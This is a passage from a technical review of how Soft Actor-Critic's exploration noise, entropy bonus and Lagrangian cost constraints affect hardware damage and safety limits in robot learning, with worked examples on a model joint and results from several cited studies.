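Δ is the distance between the command's two limits. A constant command costs 0, and a command that jumps from one limit to the other at every step costs 100. The team trained SAC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each method. The results for Ant, a four-legged robot, and Hopper, a one-legged one, were:

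| Exploration during training | Ant return | Ant cost | Hopper return | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean command only) | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary SAC noise | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Correlated noise | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| Noise on the policy's weights | 3,294 | 2.1 | 1,685 | 2.2 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
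| gSDE, redrawn every episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

On Ant, redrawing every eight steps cut the cost by about a quarter, to 3.9. The gain in return was within the uncertainty, with standard errors of 52 and 64. The commands were still rough. Scaled to the example joint, the remaining cost corresponds to a typical change of 3.9 N m per command, compared with 4.5 N m for ordinary noise. Much of the cost comes from the running motion itself, because even training without noise had a cost of 2.0.

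Noise on the policy's weights did better than gSDE on Ant when judged mainly on smoothness, but it learned poorly on Hopper. The comparison may slightly favour gSDE, because the team tuned SAC's settings for gSDE and kept them for the other methods, saying they worked better than the original SAC settings. Raffin later tested shorter intervals between redraws. On Ant, the cost was 4.7 with a redraw every two steps and 3.8 with one every four, so redrawing every four steps gave most of the benefit of redrawing every eight.

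### Time-correlated noise

Another remedy keeps SAC's formula and changes only the sequence of random numbers. Engineers describe such a sequence by its spectrum, where power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. Independent draws are *white* noise (β = 0), which has equal power at all frequencies. *Pink* noise (β = 1) and *red* noise (β = 2) have more of their power in slow changes. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) shows this with random walks, which change direction more often and stay closer to their starting point when β is low.

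López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, tested these sequences with SAC on three simulated tasks for a robot arm and one for a robotic hand. Each random number kept the same Gaussian distribution, so only its correlation with its neighbours changed. They used coloured noise to collect data and independent draws for the gradient updates, which off-policy learning allows.

Jerk here is the average of (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)², which is zero when the command is constant or changes at a constant rate, and six times the variance when the noise is independent at each step. With an untrained policy, the gripper's farthest distance from its start in a 50-step episode averaged 24.5 cm with white noise and 61.4 cm with red noise, which produced about a twentieth of the jerk.

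Training narrowed the gap. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with 30 runs per task. Learning speed is the average success rate over all of training. Both performance columns give the difference from white noise in standard deviations.

| Noise | Jerk relative to white | Learning speed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink | 0.53 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Red | 0.32 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
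| gSDE, redrawn every episode | 0.44 | −0.75 | −0.52 |

Most of the gain in learning speed came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. On the task of picking up a block, learning was significantly slower with 15 of the 48 coloured sequences than with white noise. López and Cruz suggest that correlated noise can hold the gripper open or shut for long periods, which makes a successful grasp harder to find. The poor result for gSDE applies only to one redraw per episode, since López and Cruz did not test the eight-step interval.

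The colour used late in training had no measurable effect on learning, but ending with red instead of white noise cut jerk by 40 to 51 per cent. An engineer could therefore start with whichever colour gives the best learning and fade towards red. The best starting colour varies between tasks. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) concludes that the choice depends on how much exploration the task requires. In Raffin and colleagues' running tasks, an older type of correlated noise clearly reduced the return on Ant. López and Cruz caution that red noise may suit their short episodes better than long ones. They measured the jerk of simulated commands, so the benefit for real gears is untested.

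Smoother noise protects the gears, but it also carries a machine further, which helps exploration and can make a collision more likely near a limit. Suppose the example joint is at rest 0.5 rad from its stop, with a mean torque of zero. Under independent noise, the chance of hitting the stop within a second is below 0.1 per cent. If the joint instead holds one random draw for the whole second, the chance is about 29 per cent. Real coloured noise lies between these extremes, and a trained policy would correct some of the drift.

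### Filters and smoothness penalties

A low-pass filter blends each new command with earlier ones, so a random jump reaches the motor as a gradual change. It works with any algorithm, and it made two hours of training on the neck possible. However, it also delays braking. With the simplest 2 Hz filter, the example joint takes 0.08 s to build up about two thirds of full braking. Its stopping distance from 4 rad/s grows from 0.4 to about 0.66 rad, so braking must begin by 0.34 rad instead of 0.6. The filter's output also depends on past commands, so the policy needs them in its state. If the policy has learned with the filter in place, the delay usually remains after training. Repeating each command for several steps also adds delay, because the controller reacts less often.

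Smoothness penalties change what the policy learns. A common version subtracts a multiple of (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)² from the reward. With independent noise of constant spread, the expected value of that square is

(change in the mean command)² + 2σ²

Training can shrink the first term by making the mean command smoother. The second term is about 1.6 (N m)² for the example joint at the default noise, and if the penalty narrows the distribution, SAC's automatic tuning widens it again. A penalty therefore smooths the finished controller more than it smooths exploration.

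The available evidence fits this account. Raffin and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Mysore and colleagues that penalised abrupt changes and reduced a real robot's energy use after training. Mysore and colleagues trained only in simulation because the method left the exploration rough. In their hardware experiments, Raffin and colleagues combined a small smoothness penalty with gSDE.

### Action ranges that start narrow and widen

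The size of the commands also matters, because a large jump in a legged robot's target joint angle produces a large torque, and random commands over the full range soon make the robot fall. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) estimates that each fall of the study's Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, wastes 5 to 10 seconds, or 100 to 200 time steps, besides the physical damage.

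The narrow fixed range in Smith's earlier walking experiments sped up learning, but it also limits how well a robot can eventually walk. The new method starts with a narrow range around a standing pose and widens it during training. It does so through a penalty in the actor's objective:

maximise E[ Q(s, a) − 10 Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − ε) ]

Commands run from −1 to 1, and ε marks the edge of the preferred range. At ε = 0.2, a command of 0.5 loses 3 units of predicted return. ε grows a little at every step. A separate network predicts the robot's next state. If its error exceeds a threshold, as it might on unfamiliar ground, the range shrinks by a tenth and then starts growing again.

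On the real robot, both versions trained for 80,000 steps, or roughly 80 minutes. The robot learned faster at first with the fixed narrow range but levelled off at 0.44 m/s, while with the widening range it reached 0.62 m/s. The team also tried the full range without any penalty, but the robot moved too violently to collect even a small amount of data.

In simulations with five seeds, falls became much more frequent when the range widened at a constant rate regardless of the prediction error. They increased further when the program clipped commands at the edge of the range instead of penalising them. Moving the penalty into the reward gave high returns but no forward motion.

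The gains had exceptions. When the team froze one leg joint, the policy from the narrow range coped better at first, and the other policy needed more training to catch up. Smith and colleagues also state that their method does not aim to prevent every failure, which could be a more serious problem on larger robots.

The approach depends on whether commands set target angles or torques. A small angle command keeps the robot near a stable pose, but a small torque command may be too weak to stop it. If the example joint is moving at 4 rad/s, a hard cap of 2 N m would lengthen its stopping distance from 0.4 to 2 rad.

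### Random commands and varied states

All these remedies assume that random commands lead to varied experience. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) shows that they do not always do so. In its simplest simulation, a point mass had to reach a goal on a plane, and one parameter set how strongly commands could push it sideways. SAC solved the task at full strength but failed when the sideways effect was a thousandth as strong, because equally random commands hardly changed the mass's sideways position.

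Their method, Maximum Diffusion RL or MaxDiff, replaces the entropy of the commands with a measure of how much the states vary:

r(s, a) + (α/2) log det C(s)

The matrix C(s) describes how the machine's state varies over a short motion from s. If the state varies independently in each direction, the determinant of C(s) is the product of the variances. Doubling the variance in a direction that is hard to move in then adds the same bonus as doubling it in an easy one. The objective reduces to SAC's when the machine can follow any path through its states.

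MaxDiff succeeded at every strength tested. The implementation adds MaxDiff's bonus to NN-MPPI, a planner that uses a learned model of the machine, so a comparison with SAC also reflects the difference between planning and replay. NN-MPPI without the bonus is a fairer comparison, and it also failed on the sideways task. MaxDiff's guarantees require that the machine can recover from every state. Berrueta and colleagues note that a simulated four-legged robot violates this condition when it flips onto its back, and that a real robot can violate it by breaking.

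Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, tested MaxDiff on hardware. Their robot tilts a platform on six soft, 3D-printed actuators to balance a sliding puck, and it learned without resets or simulation. They ran five seeds of each method:

| Task | NN-MPPI error | MaxDiff error | SAC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the centre | 1.98 cm | 3.72 cm | 6.38 cm |
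| Balance at any chosen point | 5.26 cm | 4.37 cm | 6.51 cm |

SAC came last on both tasks, even though it trained for five times as many steps as the other methods on the first. MaxDiff's bonus helped only on the harder task. At the centre, MaxDiff was more likely than plain NN-MPPI to oscillate quickly and send the puck into the walls, so an objective that favours varied states does not necessarily produce gentle motion. For the harder task, the team also had to start with targets near the centre and gradually spread them outwards. Otherwise the puck often got stuck in a corner, where the robot learned almost nothing.

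The team then disabled three of the six actuators midway through training, making them buckle in some runs and cutting them with bolt cutters in others. MaxDiff kept learning and ended up balancing the puck at the centre almost as well as with intact actuators. The team did not repeat this test with SAC or plain NN-MPPI, so the result does not show that the exploration bonus was responsible. The robot also had spare capacity, since the task needed only two directions of tilt from six actuators.

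### Hazards that smoother noise leaves in place

The roughest commands often come before learning starts. SAC implementations usually fill the buffer with uniformly random commands first, 1,000 of them in López and Cruz's runs and 10,000 in Raffin and colleagues' simulations. On the example joint, 10,000 commands take 200 s. Their standard deviation is 5.8 N m, over six times that of the default noise, and their continuity cost is 16.7, compared with 0.4 for default noise around a steady mean. López and Cruz switched on coloured noise only after this phase, so an engineer who uses coloured noise on a real machine should check the warm-up commands separately. Drawing those commands from a narrower range would make them gentler.

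Falls can come from learned movements as well as from noise. Raffin reports that when bert, a cat-sized robot with springs in its legs, learned from scratch, it tended to load the springs and attempt a backflip, and a person had to intervene. A backflip requires coordinated commands, so smoother noise would not prevent it. The team fitted safety bars to stop the robot tipping over, because a fall could damage its case and electronics.

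Bert's Wi-Fi connection also caused delays. The robot's policy received earlier states and commands to help compensate, but braking commands could still arrive late.

Manual resets and interventions bring people close to a machine that is still learning. A treadmill and a simple recovery routine handled part of the resetting for Bert, but someone still had to reset it after some falls. In the same project, a safety driver for a small racing car ended each episode before a crash. Limits on jerk do little to protect a person within reach of a robot, because a smooth movement can still be fast and forceful. Cutting motor power before a reset protects them more directly.

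### Records of damage

Few of these experiments give enough detail to calculate a failure rate:

| Machine | Damage during learning | Count or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot neck, Raffin and colleagues | Tendon damage under ordinary SAC noise | No count, and no running time before the stop |
| Go1, Smith and colleagues | Some physical damage from each fall | Falls counted in simulation and in tests on new terrain, but no list of broken parts |
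| Soft platform, Avtges and colleagues | No unintended breakages | More than 80 hours of operation |
| Open Ant | One broken leg | 15 trials, or about 20 hours |

Avtges and colleagues also mention an earlier soft robot arm whose actuators broke during a 20-hour training run, but do not say how many broke. Their own record of 80 hours without a breakage is the most informative because it includes the operating time. But if breakages occur at a constant rate, that record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of one every 27 hours.

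Parts can also change long before they break. After about 80 hours of use, one of the platform's actuators measured 124 mm at rest, compared with 136 mm for a new one, and extended 12 per cent further per motor turn.

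## Whether entropy steers a controller away from its limits

Exploration noise can damage a machine, but SAC's entropy bonus also influences where the machine goes. The critic counts future entropy as part of the return, so the controller gains by moving to states where it can vary its commands with little loss of reward. If those states lie well inside the machine's limits, the bonus creates a safety margin. After a breakdown, however, every command may have the same result, so the controller can vary its commands freely and the bonus can end up rewarding failure. Researchers have found both effects in simulation.

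### Robustness to changes in the task

Eysenbach and Levine made the older argument for entropy as a safeguard in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They imagined an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the task to lower its return.

In the simplest version, the adversary can change only the rewards. Against a policy π, with α = 1, its worst choice is

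r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The modified reward r̃ is reduced most for the commands the policy uses most, so a policy that spreads its commands loses less reward. The average of r̃ over the policy's commands is the expected reward plus the entropy. SAC's objective at α = 1 therefore equals the return under the worst reward function in a certain set.

A changed mass or a new obstacle alters the machine's motion instead. For this case, Eysenbach and Levine proved a lower bound for episodes of T steps:

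worst-case return ≥ exp( J(π; r̄) + log T )

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a)

The left side is the policy's return under the most harmful dynamics in a permitted set, and J(π; r̄) is its return under the original dynamics and a pessimistic reward r̄. Both returns include entropy. The logarithm penalizes low rewards heavily, since a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1.

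SAC is robust for the reward r only under demanding conditions. It must train on r̄ instead of r. The reward r must be positive, which rules out the example joint's negative distance unless the engineer adds a constant. H(s′|s, a), which measures how unpredictable the next state is, must be finite. For the example joint it is minus infinity, because the joint's motion contains no randomness. On a real machine with the same noise in every state, the term is a constant that the engineer can ignore.

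A budget ε limits the adversary's changes only on average, so it can still make large changes in a few states. With a finite number of actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a higher temperature widens the guarantee. SAC's default target entropy for continuous commands is negative, and at that level the same formula would guarantee nothing.

Eysenbach and Levine's simulations fit the theory. In a pushing task, SAC often steered a puck around an obstacle that was absent during training, while a deterministic policy almost always hit it. When the researchers moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight handled the larger displacements. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. Both kinds of policy handled small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy handled shifts of 1.5 to 2 cm, and neither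 handled larger ones.

SAC avoided the obstacle because it used many routes, some of which stayed open. Switching to the mean action after training would probably remove much of that variety. The blocked routes still end in collisions, which a high average return can hide. The theorem has the same weakness when used as a safety guarantee, because it bounds the return and not the number of times a machine breaks a state limit.

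Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an entropy bonus cannot exactly reproduce the worst-case return over any set of changed dynamics. If every state has the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot change the return, so the bonus would have to be zero. The bonus also does not favour predictable results, and they proved that for any temperature and any chosen amount, there is a task in which it worsens the average of the worst outcomes by that amount.

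In their maze simulations, policy entropy worked well against small scattered obstacles, but a bonus for visiting varied states worked much better when a large wall blocked part of the maze. This fits their explanation that policy entropy mostly adds noise around one main route.

### Fewer safe commands, less entropy

*Viability of Future Actions* makes a more direct argument about state limits. A policy that never leaves the viable states can spread its probability only over commands that preserve viability. This caps its entropy:

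H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln(number of viable commands in s)

Suppose the controller chooses among 201 torques for the example joint, spaced 0.1 N m apart. At 0.1 rad and 1 rad/s, all of them preserve viability, so a safe policy can have an entropy of up to ln 201, or 5.3. At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, only the 64 torques from −10 to −3.7 N m preserve viability, and the maximum falls to 4.16. With α = 0.2, the maximum entropy bonus per step is therefore 0.23 lower in the second state than in the first. At 0.6 rad and 4 rad/s, only full braking preserves viability, so a safe policy has zero entropy.

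A controller rewarded for future entropy has an incentive to slow down early. This incentive is stronger with continuous torques, because the maximum entropy of a policy that uses only safe torques is the logarithm of the safe range's width, which falls toward minus infinity as the range shrinks to zero.

A state may have many safe commands, most of which lead to states with few options. The paper therefore measures robustness by the discounted sum of the policy's future entropies, rather than by the number of safe commands in the current state. It proves that this sum never falls as α rises if the policy is optimal among safe ones. It also claims, based on experiments, that a higher sum means fewer failures under disturbances.

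### The fenced cliff and two simulated machines

The simplest experiment uses a grid in which an agent starts at the bottom left and loses 1 point of reward for each move until it reaches the right-hand column. Three cells in the bottom row form a cliff, and a fence removes any move into the cliff from the agent's options. The agent has three moves instead of four beside the cliff, which lowers the maximum entropy of its policy from 1.39 to 1.10.

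At higher temperatures, the agent's most likely path ran farther from the cliff and took longer. A rough calculation, which ignores discounting and the penalty from random moves, explains why. Moving one row higher takes one extra move but avoids three cells where the entropy cap is 0.29 lower, so the detour is worthwhile once α exceeds about 1.2. When entropy was the only objective, an agent on the left headed for the top left corner instead of the target.

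The same team trained SAC on two simulated machines, a pendulum and a one-legged hopper, with 25 seeds at each of several fixed temperatures. The pendulum started upright and was rewarded for leaning towards 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Falling past 90° brought a penalty of 90. The hopper was also penalised for falling, by 500 according to the paper's text and 300 according to its list of settings.

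The team then tested the most likely command from each trained policy with uniform random noise added to it. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure:

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to half torque | Pendulum, noise up to full torque | Hopper, no added noise | Hopper, noise up to half torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
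| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results support the argument more clearly than the hopper results. Pendulum policies trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright, giving up reward for a wider margin. The hopper's results varied greatly between seeds, and some high-temperature policies stood still, which counts as a success here because the robot does not fall.

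### What the penalty theorem proves

Restricting a controller to commands that preserve viability requires knowing which commands those are, and SAC does not learn this directly. *Viability of Future Actions* therefore replaces the restriction with a penalty p for failure. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as the restriction. With the bonus, every command has a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty makes the sampled commands perfectly safe.

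The theorem says that a penalty can come as close as the designer wants. For any small δ and ε, there is a finite penalty above which two things hold:

- The optimal policy gives each command that leaves the viable states a probability of at most δ.
- Its probabilities for the viable commands differ from the fenced policy's by less than ε.

If δ is small enough, the most likely command is viable in every viable state. A controller that always uses that command never fails.

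The proof also gives a penalty that is sufficient for the first property:

p > ( A + α(B − ln δ) ) / C

A depends on the rewards, B on the number of actions and the discount, and C on how soon the penalty follows a bad command. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 2.3α/C to the required penalty. Raising the temperature also increases the required penalty, and on an unfenced version of the cliff, any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature rose.

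C can be very small when failure comes late. On the example joint at 4 rad/s, the controller sends ten commands between the last chance to brake and the collision, and a discount of 0.99 leaves 90 per cent of the penalty. If a motor overheats 10 s after the last chance to prevent it, only 0.7 per cent remains, so the penalty must be about 150 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Applying the penalty earlier reduces this problem, whereas making it very large can make a neural critic unstable.

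The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, deterministic motion and an exactly optimal policy. Its δ also limits the probability of each command separately. At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, 137 of the joint's 201 torques would take it out of the viable states, so δ = 0.001 allows a total probability of up to 13.7 per cent of choosing one of them.

### A toy problem in which entropy favours failure

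The cap on entropy can also push a controller in the wrong direction when success requires precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) demonstrated this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* with a two-decision problem. Commands run from −1 to 1. A negative first command leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a command between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every command earns −1.

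A controller that maximises return alone chooses the good state and earns 1. SAC compares soft values, which at α = 1 are the logarithm of the integral of exp(Q) over all commands. Ignoring the discount, they are

good state: ln(0.2e + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ ln(0.2e) ≈ −0.61

bad state: ln(2/e) ≈ −0.31

Every command in the bad state has the same result, so the policy can be completely random there, which makes that state worth 0.30 more. The ideal maximum-entropy policy picks the bad state 57 per cent of the time. SAC's Gaussian centred on the wrong half of the range and sent almost all runs to the bad state, while PPO learned the right choice. A Gaussian also fits the narrow safe range poorly, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that this widened the difference in value to about 1.2.

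For other temperatures, the good state is worth about 1 + α ln 0.2 and the bad state −1 + α ln 2. The good state wins when

2 > α ln 10

The preference therefore flips at α = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. Discounting multiplies both values by the same factor, so it does not change this threshold.

The state in which a penalty applies matters as much as the penalty's size. Changing the penalty for missing the safe range from −20 to −2,000 would not help, because the ideal policy in the good state almost never misses that range. Lowering the reward in the bad state from −1 to −1.31 would make the good state preferable.

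Zhang and colleagues extended the example into a theorem. They take any task with continuous actions and add states in which some commands continue the task and others end it. They can make the maximum-entropy policy behave in any way they like at a chosen state, including as badly as possible, by choosing the width of each range of commands and the final reward. A suitable reward for continuing leaves the policy with the highest ordinary return unchanged. The theorem shows that longer training cannot remove the problem, but not how often real machines have such states.

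### Vehicles, quadrotors and legged robots

To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five seeds in each simulated task. SAC did worse on three:

- **Vehicle:** The task was to follow a curved track at speed, with tyre slip. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC steered farther away, while PPO braked and steered back.
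- **Quadrotor:** SAC learned to follow a path when it controlled only total thrust and pitch. It failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds, but PPO succeeded.
- **Quadruped:** PPO also earned higher rewards on a simulated version of the OpenCat robot, which has eight joints.

For the vehicle and quadrotor, the researchers trained an extra critic without entropy on the data SAC had collected. This critic gave high values to a small region of corrective commands, whereas SAC's own critic gave higher values to commands that led towards failure. The data therefore contained evidence that the corrective commands were better, but future entropy outweighed it in SAC's value estimates.

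SAC beat PPO on three other tasks. It balanced a two-link arm upright, found a way around a wall that trapped PPO, and learned faster on the hopper. Entropy helped in these tasks because it led the policy to try commands that seemed worse at the time. At one point the hopper leaned forward into a risky position that eventually led to a better gait. A fall during such exploration does little harm in simulation, but on hardware it could break the leg.

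SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so the researchers also tested a modified SAC called SAC-AdaEnt. It trains critics with and without future entropy and compares their values for several sampled commands. If the two sets differ too much, the actor learns from the critic without entropy. Average scores, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
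| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is good evidence that future entropy was part of the problem. The vehicle's scores improved too, but they varied so much that the gain is less certain. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, and it did not beat PPO on either. Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly becomes unrealistic with many commands.

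### What decides the direction

The two 2025 studies are compatible. Entropy draws a controller towards states where the choice of command matters little. On the fenced cliff, the agent cannot fail, so the bonus only compares safe routes and favours the roomier one. In the toy problem, the state with the most freedom is the failure. A controller prefers the careful route when

reward advantage of the careful route + failure penalty > α × entropy gained by failing

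The toy problem has a reward advantage of 2, no extra penalty and an entropy gain of ln 10, which gives the threshold of 0.87.

The entropy gain can be large if the episode continues after a failure. Suppose the example joint's gearbox breaks and every torque then has the same result. The policy can now spread commands over the whole range, for an entropy of 0.69 per step, while a careful policy might have an entropy of −1. With α = 0.2 and a discount of 0.99, the total bonus is about 34 units higher with the broken joint, so a penalty of 20 would not cancel the gain.

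Ending the episode at failure stops the entropy bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* treats this as an additional penalty, which is correct while entropy is positive. But at SAC's default target of −1 per command, the bonus is negative. With α = 0.2, it reduces the joint's return by 0.2 per step, and ending the episode avoids a loss of up to 20 units. This makes early failure more attractive, so the collision penalty must be large enough to offset this as well.

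*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) described both directions of this effect and demonstrated the positive one. On a chain of five positions, each step before the end carried a penalty of 0.05, but random commands earned a bonus of about 0.14. With a fixed temperature, SAC hardly ever reached the end. In another simulation, a two-legged walker did the splits and stayed there, which avoided the penalty for falling and let it keep collecting the bonus.

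They also tested a version of SAC that keeps entropy in the actor's update but removes it from the critic. It performed as well as standard SAC or better and was about as robust to disturbances. That version isn't rewarded for reaching states with many safe commands, so SAC's robustness doesn't come only from valuing future entropy. Removing entropy from the critic prevents the bonus from rewarding failure, but it also removes the margin seen on the fenced cliff.

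The narrower the safe range, the more entropy bonus a controller loses by staying within it. Each tenfold narrowing reduces the bonus by 2.3α per command. At α = 0.2, keeping a joint within a range ten times narrower for two seconds, or 100 commands, loses about 29 units after discounting. A quadrotor that needs exact rotor speeds incurs this loss throughout its flight. Zhan and colleagues allowed less entropy for a simulated two-legged walker, as they did for their humanoid, because random commands made it fall.

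Lowering the temperature α makes failure less attractive, but it also shrinks the safety margin. When robustness matters, *Viability of Future Actions* therefore advises against reducing α late in training, which automatic tuning often does. Yu and colleagues note that the official SAC program starts at α = 1 and usually lowers it, so a penalty that is sufficient at the end of training may be too small at the start. Some methods instead adjust the penalty's weight during training.

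### The mean action and the commands sent during training

Most of the evidence for a safety margin concerns a finished controller that uses its most likely command, which SAC's mean action approximates. During training, the machine instead receives randomly sampled commands, some of which can be unsafe even when the mean command is safe.

The margin also takes time to appear, because future entropy can steer the joint away from its stop only after the critic has learned that some commands there lead to failure.

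Until then, even a small risk per command adds up. Two hours of training at 50 commands a second involves 360,000 commands. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating a limit, the expected number of violations is 36. A joint that broke at its first violation would last 10,000 commands on average, or 200 s.

To cut the chance of any violation in two hours to about 1 per cent, the risk per command would have to fall to about 3 in 100 million. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9 N m, and ignoring tanh, the mean command would need to stay about 4.9 N m inside the edge of the viable range. At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, the controller would therefore have to brake with a mean torque of about 8.6 N m, out of the 10 N m available.

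## Penalties and cost limits learned during training

The right size for a fixed failure penalty depends on the temperature, the discount and the rewards, and an engineer seldom knows it before training. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises the return subject to a limit on expected discounted cost, E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ. The engineer sets the limit ξ, and the algorithm raises or lowers the penalty until the policy stays within it. In the joint example, each collision with the stop has a cost of 1.

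### SAC with a second multiplier

SAC already handles one constraint this way, because its temperature acts as a price on missing entropy. The budget adds a price λ on excess cost:

L(π, α, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r ] + α( entropy − target entropy ) − λ( E[ Σ γᵗ c ] − ξ )

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the two multipliers, neither of which can go below zero, to lower it. The resulting algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, also trains a cost critic on the replayed transitions:

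Q_C(s, a) ← c(s, a) + γ E[ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

SAC's habit of taking the smaller of two estimates would be risky here, since an underestimate of cost hides danger. The actor's loss gains one term, and λ follows the gap between the budget and the average cost C of recent episodes:

actor loss = E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ Q_C(s, a) ]

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( C − ξ ) )

The step size η determines how many violations it takes to learn the penalty. Suppose λ starts at zero, changes once per episode and must reach 4.8 before the joint reliably brakes in time. Each episode adds η times its excess cost, so the excess costs must sum to 4.8/η. With η = 0.05, that means 96 collisions beyond the budget. With η = 0.5, it means about ten, but λ then swings more widely. An engineer could start λ near 4.8, but would need to know that value before training.

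*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting oscillation. If λ reacts slowly, the policy breaks the limit in the meantime. PID Lagrangian methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, add terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that drive the cost, but its tests are all in simulation.

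Some methods learn a separate λ for each state, which could concentrate the penalty near the stop. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network producing these multipliers can worsen the oscillation and penalise safe states close to a hazard. Its method adds an immediate penalty for violations to steady training.

### How the multiplier and the temperature conflict

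With a cost critic, SAC's ideal policy chooses each command with probability proportional to exp((Q − λQ_C)/α). Raising λ makes risky commands rarer, and raising α makes them more common.

Suppose a risky torque gains 1 unit of return over a safe one but adds a 50 per cent chance of collision. At α = 0.2 and λ = 4.8, a policy choosing between the two picks the risky torque about 0.1 per cent of the time. Doubling α raises that to about 3 per cent, and λ must then rise to about 7.5 to restore the original rate.

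The cost penalty can cause the entropy temperature α to rise. As the penalty multiplier λ increases, the policy concentrates on a narrow range of braking torques near the stop, its average entropy falls below the target, and automatic tuning raises α. Noise then increases in every state, collisions return, and λ rises again. Algorithms commonly update α and λ separately. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022), for example, gives each multiplier its own loss.

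If a policy can meet both constraints, the multipliers may settle. But at 0.58 rad and 4 rad/s, only torques from −10 to about −7.4 N m keep the joint in a viable state. Even a policy that spreads its commands evenly over that range has an entropy of −1.35, below SAC's default target of −1. Higher entropy in other states can compensate, because the target applies to an average. But if most of the task takes place this close to a limit, no safe policy can reach the target. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) notes that the temperature then grows to infinity. λ would have to keep increasing too. The obvious remedy is to lower the target entropy.

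*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) found in simulation that tuning α holds entropy close to its target. When a policy reaches states with many safe commands, α therefore falls, which reduces the entropy bonus for staying there.

### An average within budget and a broken gearbox

Now let the cost be the energy the joint delivers to its stop, ½ × 0.5 × v². A touch at 1 rad/s delivers 0.25 J and an impact at 4 rad/s delivers 4 J. Suppose the gearbox breaks above 3 J and the budget is 0.5 J per episode.

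In 100 simulated episodes, the joint stays clear of the stop in 90, hits it at 1 rad/s in six and hits it at 4 rad/s in four. The impact energy totals 17.5 J, or 0.175 J per episode, about a third of the budget. SAC-Lagrangian would therefore lower λ, even though the 4 rad/s impacts destroy the gearbox and a real joint with this policy would last 25 episodes on average.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the costly tail instead. It is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes:

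CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − ε to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below. With ε = 0.1, CVaR here is the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost, which is 1.75 J. This is well over budget, so an algorithm that constrains CVaR would raise λ.

CVaR is still an average, though. If the engineer had set the budget at the breaking point of 3 J, a CVaR of 1.75 J would have been within it, because the average includes the six light touches as well as the four impacts. With ε = 0.04, the CVaR would be 4 J and exceed the budget. But a smaller ε leaves fewer episodes to average, so the estimate becomes noisier.

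In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured average cost over all episodes and over the worst tenth on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost for contact with hazards, and in the velocity tasks it incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The budget was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On one task, pushing a box past hazards, SAC-Lagrangian's cost averaged 8 over all episodes but 76 over the worst tenth.

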